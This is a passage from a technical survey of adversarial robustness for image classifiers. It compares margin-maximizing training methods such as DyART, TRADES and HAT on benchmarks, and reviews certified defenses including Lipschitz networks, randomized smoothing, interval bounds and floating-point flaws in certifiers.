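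DyART's lead over TRADES at 8 levels is 0.41 points. The reported spreads are ±0.14 for DyART and ±0.19 for TRADES. If these are standard deviations between runs, the lead is less than twice their combined size. The spreads also exclude uncertainty from the choice of test images, which would be about 0.3 points for a 10,000-image test set if the two networks disagreed on one image in ten. DyART's lead over adversarial training is large enough to be real, but its lead over TRADES at this budget might not be.

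Two other results make an advantage for DyART over TRADES more believable. When Xu and colleagues replaced batch normalization with a method that doesn't depend on the batch, every defense became weaker, but DyART beat TRADES at all five budgets and had higher clean accuracy. At 8 levels, DyART scored 50.03% and TRADES 49.29%. The second DyART setting in the table, from a test of twelve settings, matches or slightly beats TRADES at the smaller budgets, leads it by 2 points at 16 levels, and has clean accuracy a point higher.

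However, TRADES also has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, and the comparison includes only one value of it. At 8 levels, the twelve DyART settings score from 53.50% to 54.82%. All of them beat adversarial training, but only six beat TRADES.

The baselines may matter more than the settings. RobustBench lists an AWP network, trained without extra data, with 56.17% robust accuracy and 85.36% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 1.5 points higher than DyART's and 2.3 points higher than that of the AWP network Xu and colleagues trained. The RobustBench network is somewhat deeper, a WideResNet-34-10, and AWP can build on either TRADES or ordinary adversarial training, which may explain part of the difference. A network of the same size from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) has 58.04% robust accuracy and 85.32% clean accuracy, also without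 extra data. DyART was therefore the best method in its own comparison at 8 levels, but not the best published one.

On Tiny-ImageNet, with a ResNet-18, DyART had the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy at every budget:

| Training | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.09 | 38.82 | 30.18 | 16.46 | 7.74 | 3.05 |
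| TRADES | 46.68 | 37.84 | 29.85 | 16.76 | 8.97 | 4.43 |
| MART | 45.51 | 36.68 | 29.15 | 17.79 | 9.91 | 5.31 |
| DyART | 49.71 | 39.30 | 30.69 | 18.02 | 10.08 | 5.65 |

MART is the closest competing method at 8 levels. Its robust accuracy is 0.23 points lower, which is within the reported spread, but its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower. The exponential seems to help more on this dataset. Raising α from 0 to 5 with the same threshold of 32 levels raised clean accuracy from 46.2% to 49.7% and left robust accuracy at 8 levels unchanged.

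DyART takes about 2.2 times as long to train as standard adversarial training. On a ResNet-18, one step took 1,171 milliseconds, against 531 for adversarial training and 573 for TRADES. DyART also needs more tuning, because the user has to choose α, r₀, λ and β. It sometimes failed completely if the learning rate was too low during the burn-in period of ordinary training. With batch normalization, Xu and colleagues had to limit the size of the gradients to keep training stable.

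### Stronger attacks on DyART

Nobody appears to have published an attack designed for DyART. Ngnawé and colleagues ran the untargeted FAB attack on one DyART network, but they used it to rank images, not to find the lowest possible accuracy.

On RobustBench, the DyART network's best known robust accuracy equals its AutoAttack score, so no one has submitted an attack that lowers it further. The network has no added component like MeanSparse's, and for ordinary single networks on the leaderboard, the largest known correction to an AutoAttack score is 0.13 points. A correction of that size would barely affect DyART's lead over adversarial training.

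Brooks and colleagues kept two DyART networks. One held up under AutoAttack and the other lost nearly all its accuracy, so a new DyART network needs its own AutoAttack test.

### More training images

Like other defenses, DyART improves a great deal with more data. When Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 10 million additional images from a diffusion model, clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 93.69%, robust accuracy at 8 levels from 54.69% to 63.89%, and the mean margin up to 16 levels from 8.6 to 9.9. The extra images added about 1.3 levels to the mean margin, compared with 0.3 from switching from adversarial training to DyART without them.

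These are the RobustBench results for networks with the same architecture that also trained on generated images:

| Method | Generated images | Clean | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) | 20 million | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| DyART (2023) | 10 million | 93.69 | 63.89 |
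| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) | 100 million | 87.50 | 63.38 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because DyART's images came from the generator used in that work. DyART is 3.4 points less robust and 1.25 points more accurate on clean images. It had half as many images, and Xu and colleagues trained it for fewer passes with a smaller learning rate and did not tune its settings for the larger dataset. More training might well have narrowed the gap, but these results give no evidence that DyART makes better use of generated images than adversarial training does. Better images probably explain much of DyART's advantage over the 2021 network.

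DyART ranked 18th of 98 robust models on the leaderboard in April 2026, the highest of the margin-maximizing defenses discussed so far. The leading network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, the latter almost identical to DyART's. That network, a WideResNet-94-16, is much larger than DyART's and was trained on 300 million generated images. The difference of nearly 10 points in robust accuracy is therefore better evidence about the effect of scale than about the choice of training loss.

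### Margins that grow too large

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) disagree that training should keep enlarging margins. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, they found that adversarial training moves the boundary farther than necessary in certain adversarial directions, and they argue that this lowers clean accuracy.

Too large a margin for one image can leave another vulnerable. Suppose there are only two classes, and two images of different classes are 20 levels apart in ℓ∞. The line between them must cross the decision boundary, so their margins can add up to at most 20. Margins of 10 and 10 protect both images against perturbations of 8 levels. If one margin grows to 14, the other can be at most 6, which is too small to protect against those perturbations. If the boundary moves past the second image, the network misclassifies it even without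 an attack.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) makes a similar argument about the training budget. As ε grows, more perturbed images, especially those that start near the boundary, end up among unperturbed images of another class. Training on them with their original labels pushes the boundary into the other class's region.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabeled examples to training. A second network, trained without any defense, supplies the labels. An example beyond the boundary with a rival class's label keeps training from pushing the boundary as far outward, so the margin in that direction grows less.

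Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, the project's code page, report AutoAttack results with a million generated images from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). RobustBench has results from that earlier work with the same architectures and the same number of generated images, which allows a fairly direct comparison (accuracies in percent, with a budget of 8/255):

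| Network | Original clean | Original AutoAttack | HAT clean | HAT AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53 | 56.66 | 86.86 | 57.09 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33 | 60.75 | 88.16 | 60.97 |

HAT raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points on the small network and 0.8 on the large one, and robust accuracy rose slightly on both. HAT's ResNet-18, trained without extra data, had 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% accuracy under AutoAttack.

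*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) found a smaller benefit when it retrained several methods on a ResNet-18 without extra data. HAT had 83.05% clean accuracy and 49.60% under AutoAttack, while TRADES had 82.41% and 49.63%. The paper's own method, ARoW, penalizes less robust images more heavily and scored 82.53% and 51.33%. Prioritizing vulnerable images can therefore help under AutoAttack, although GAIRAT, which also prioritizes them, scored only 41.35% in the same test. With extra data, ARoW beat HAT by only 0.11 points.

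HAT also compares well with DyART on Tiny-ImageNet. With the same architecture and no extra data, HAT had 52.60% clean accuracy and 18.14% robust accuracy at 8 levels, against DyART's 49.71% and 18.02%. The robust accuracies are practically equal, but HAT's clean accuracy is almost 3 points higher. Two groups trained these networks with different settings, so the method may not account for all of that difference.

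These results fit the claim about excessive margins but don't prove it, because accuracy at a single budget can't show whether the largest margins shrank. Comparing DyART's own settings tests the claim more directly. With α = 0 and λ = 1000, raising the threshold r₀ from 16 to 20 levels left robust accuracy at 8 levels almost unchanged, at 54.78% and 54.82%. Robust accuracy at 16 levels rose from 21.55% to 24.80%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.10% to 82.23%. The additional margin was useful if perturbations of 16 levels matter, but if only those of up to 8 levels do, it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 3 points for no useful gain in robustness.

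*Robust Alignment* (2026), which cites Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, proposes another way to reconcile clean accuracy with robustness in adversarial training. RobustBench is little help in judging the newest methods, because in April 2026 its latest CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entries dated from 2024, and none of the entries added after DyART was a new margin-maximizing defense.

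## Margins with a proof

Some defenses train a network to enlarge a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the margin, instead of a distance estimated by an attack. If the proof is correct and the code implements it correctly, no attack can find an adversarial example inside that radius. Gradient masking can't inflate the radius, because calculating it doesn't involve an attack.

### From a logit margin to a radius

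The simplest certificate needs a network whose logits can't change too fast. Suppose the vector of all its logits is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, meaning that a perturbation of length ‖δ‖₂ moves the vector by at most ‖δ‖₂. The logit margin falls fastest if the true class's logit drops and the rival's rises by the same amount, a. The vector has then moved by √(a² + a²) = √2 · a, and the logit margin has fallen by 2a. So a perturbation can lower the logit margin by at most √2 · ‖δ‖₂, and the answer can't change within

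certified radius = logit margin / √2.

A logit margin of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.212. This covers the most common budget for these networks, an ℓ2 length of 36/255 (about 0.141), which requires a logit margin of 0.2. If the network has Lipschitz constant L instead of 1, the radius is the logit margin divided by √2 · L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also states the result for other norms, and in ℓ∞ the √2 becomes 2.

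Multiplying all the logits by 10 also multiplies L by 10, so the radius stays the same. The losses based on class centers did not divide by L, and CLEVER only estimated L from sampled gradients, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound on L.

Brau and colleagues plotted the logit margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for two networks. On an ordinary ResNet-56, the margin was 10.2 at the photograph itself but fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph, which requires a logit margin of only 0.34.

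### Lipschitz-margin training

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on L. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. But the product can be far larger than L. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together leave every input unchanged, so L is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

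Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, put the bound into the training loss. They choose a target radius c and add √2 · c · L to every logit except the true class's. With logits of 3, 1 and 0.5, L = 2 and c = 0.5, the other two logits rise to 2.41 and 1.91. The true class still leads because its certified radius, 2/(2√2) = 0.71, exceeds the target. If another class led, training would have to raise the logit margin or lower L.

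On a small MNIST network with ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, and the median perturbation that DeepFool found was 0.97. With Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius was 1.02. The median margin must have grown, because it was at most 0.97 with ordinary training and at least 1.02 with Lipschitz-margin training. Attack results alone cannot establish this, because they give only upper bounds on the margin.

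The evidence is weaker for a larger network, a 16-layer wide residual network trained on SVHN. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy rose from 21.0% with weight decay to 55.1% with Lipschitz-margin training, while clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. But the median certified radius was only 0.029. The attack ran for 100 iterations without restarts, so a stronger attack might have lowered the 55.1% considerably.

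### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

Later designs avoid the loose product by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. If every layer's constant is 1, the product is also 1. Some methods add a penalty that makes the weights approximately orthogonal. Others calculate each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) use such a formula in BRONet, which they introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*.

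*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies each one by a small rotation at every update. It also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the features by one position and so preserve lengths exactly. Because the updates take little computation, the method scales to networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

A 1-Lipschitz network still needs large logit margins, but it can't achieve them on every image because the limit on its slope also limits how complicated a function it can learn. Lai and colleagues therefore use a loss that gives less weight to images once their margins are large. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli likewise argued for avoiding excessive margins. On CIFAR-100, the loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. On CIFAR-10, it raised the larger BRONet's certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 36/255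 but lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255.

These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, in percent. AOL is an earlier design from 2022.

| Network | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
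| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

In the last two rows, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 5.5 points on clean images but by only 1.3 points at 108/255, and it has more than seven times as many parameters. More data helped BRONet more than the newer architecture did. The data added 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255.

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet had 40.7% certified accuracy at the same radius, using 2 million generated images that LipNeXt did not use. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network that reached 22.4% certified accuracy. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison reached 14.2%.

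The LipNeXt paper's main comparison has no AutoAttack scores, so clean accuracy is its only upper bound on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, the best LipNeXt model's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 81.7% (certified) to 92.7% (clean).

### How small 36/255 is

With an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, the squared changes to an image's color values, measured in brightness levels, can sum to at most 36² = 1,296. An attacker can change one value by 36 levels or 1,296 values by one level each, but can't change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by even one level. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by 8 levels, which gives a total change with an ℓ2 length more than 12 times the 36/255 budget.

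LipNeXt's 81.7% therefore doesn't mean it is more robust than the adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which keeps almost 74% accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

Adversarial training looks stronger in a fairer comparison, within ℓ2. The network from 2020 that kept 67.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5 used no extra images. At a smaller budget of 108/255, or about 0.42, the best certified accuracy in the table is 55.8%, with generated images. But accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the real difference may be smaller.

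### The linear region around an image

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is linear. Each image therefore lies in a region where the network is linear, and the linear estimate of the image's margin can be wrong only if the decision boundary lies outside that region.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses this to obtain a certificate:

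certified radius = min( distance to the region's edge , distance to the linear decision boundary ).

Both distances are easy to compute because each unit's input is also linear inside the region. The distance at which a unit would switch is the absolute value of its input divided by the dual norm of that input's gradient.

Suppose the logit margin at distance δ from the image is 1 − 0.1δ until δ = 0.2, where a unit switches on and the margin starts falling at a rate of 4. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 1/0.1 = 10, but the logit margin reaches zero at 0.445. The certificate is the smaller of 10 and 0.2, so it gives 0.2, which is a correct lower bound but less than half the true distance. If the logit margin fell at a rate of 8 from the start, the linear estimate would be 0.125, inside the linear region, and the certificate would equal the true distance.

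The method adds a term to the training loss that enlarges both distances. Flattening the function at the image was enough to satisfy the Elsayed loss, but it doesn't help here once the edge of the region is closer than the estimated boundary. A large network has so many units that one of them is likely to switch very close to the image, so the formula alone will often give a tiny radius. The paper reports much better provable robustness when it checks the networks with two other verification methods, especially a combinatorial solver.

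### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing can provide a certificate for any classifier, whatever its architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up, the ℓ2 certificate is

certified radius = σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

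Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.37. Brau and colleagues point out that this guarantee is another Lipschitz certificate. Each Φ⁻¹ term can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so their difference, which takes the place of the logit margin, falls by at most 2/σ per unit.

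Zhai and colleagues designed MACER to maximize this radius during training:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · max( 0 , target radius − certified radius ),

with the second term only for images that the smoothed classifier gets right. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so they average the predicted probabilities over 16 noisy copies instead. The hinge also keeps the training stable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1. MACER needs no attack during training.

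They compared MACER with training on noisy images and with adversarial training of the smoothed classifier. These are the CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.25, with certified accuracy in percent:

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Mean radius | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 75 | 60 | 43 | 26 | 0.416 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 | 0.538 | 82.9 |
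| MACER | 81 | 71 | 59 | 43 | 0.556 | 61.6 |

MACER does best up to a radius of 0.5, but adversarial training is 4 points better at 0.75. MACER also has the largest mean radius at every noise level tested, although Sun and colleagues' criticism of that measure applies. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 increases MACER's mean radius from 0.556 to 0.792 but lowers its accuracy at radius 0 from 81% to 45%.

Unlike the other certificates, this one holds only with high probability, because a program has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from a sample. Even if the network gives all n noisy copies the same label, we can only be 99.9% sure that p₁ is at least 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, the largest radius this can certify is 0.62 for 1,000 copies and 0.95 for 100,000. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, not to the network's individual predictions.

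Smoothing certifies more images at large radii than Lipschitz networks do. MACER, a smoothing method from 2020, certified 59% of images at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network, certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42, even though it was trained with generated images. On ImageNet, MACER with σ = 0.5 certified 43% of images at a radius of 1, almost twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. But a Lipschitz network needs only one pass per image, and its certificate has no sampling error.

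### A certificate and an attack together

Most certified training in ℓ∞ uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a linear layer with weights W and bias b. If the incoming intervals have centers μ and half-widths r, then

new centers = Wμ + b, new half-widths = |W| r,

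where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the two-pixel example with w = (3, 4) and a logit margin of 2, letting each pixel change by 0.2 gives a half-width of 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. The logit margin stays above 0.6, so the answer is safe.

Interval arithmetic is exact for a single layer, but over several layers the intervals become too wide because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −2 to 2. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that training on these loose bounds works better than training on tighter ones, although it lowers clean accuracy. The best recent methods combine the loose bounds with adversarial examples, but still offer a worse trade-off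 between accuracy and robustness than adversarial training.

On MNIST, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very close. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a network that Zhang et al. (a different group from the one behind GAIRAT) had trained for provable certificates in 2020. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the verified accuracy was 93.32% and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Only 64 of the 10,000 test images withstood the attack without being certified.

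The network's published accuracy under attack, 96.38%, was therefore at least 2.4 points too high. Targeted FAB did no better, leaving accuracy at 96.84%. Square Attack alone accounted for almost all of AutoAttack's result.

The certificate also shows that the network is more robust than some other defenses on MNIST at this budget. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 92.81% for TRADES, 91.40% for MMA and 90.85% for the network by Atzmon and colleagues. These are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and all three are below the certified network's guaranteed 93.32%, so no future attack can put any of those networks ahead of it. No certificate supports a similar conclusion about the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where certified accuracies are far below those networks' AutoAttack scores.

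### When certificates fail

Certificates rely on proofs about real numbers, but computers round almost every result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, first showed that this rounding can lead a verifier to approve an unsafe image. They looked for images almost exactly ε from the decision boundary, where a small rounding error is enough to change the result.

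Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certified radii in a similar way. They succeeded on more than 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers, up to 23% against a linear classifier for MNIST and up to 15% against a neural network. To fix this, they store a lower and an upper bound for every number, so that the certificate accounts for rounding error.

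Errors in L can do more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) built a toy network with tiny weights for which an existing certifier calculated a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero. Any positive logit margin then gives an infinite certified radius. The same certifier also approved 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. To avoid such errors, they built a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof.

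L can also come out too small without any rounding, because the usual way to calculate a spectral norm approaches it from below. Stopping early therefore underestimates L, and an underestimate of 10% would turn the radius of 0.212 into 0.236. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already added a correction for this, which has a chance of failure below one in a trillion if the calculation starts from 128 random vectors. A newer method, Gram iteration, approaches the norm from above.

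A certifier that computes with exact fractions can still be wrong about a network that rounds its calculations. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to the verified certifier he had helped build. For networks with ordinary training, they occurred only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none.

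The results were worse when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding turns 0.3 into 0.3125 and 0.02 into zero. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 24 of them. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of change, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

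His remedy calculates how far rounding could move the logits anywhere within the radius and requires a logit margin large enough to cover that as well. On the original MNIST network, certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.31%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 35.95% to 27.52%, or to 16.96% without extra measurements made before deployment. Running the networks in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the loss on every model tested.
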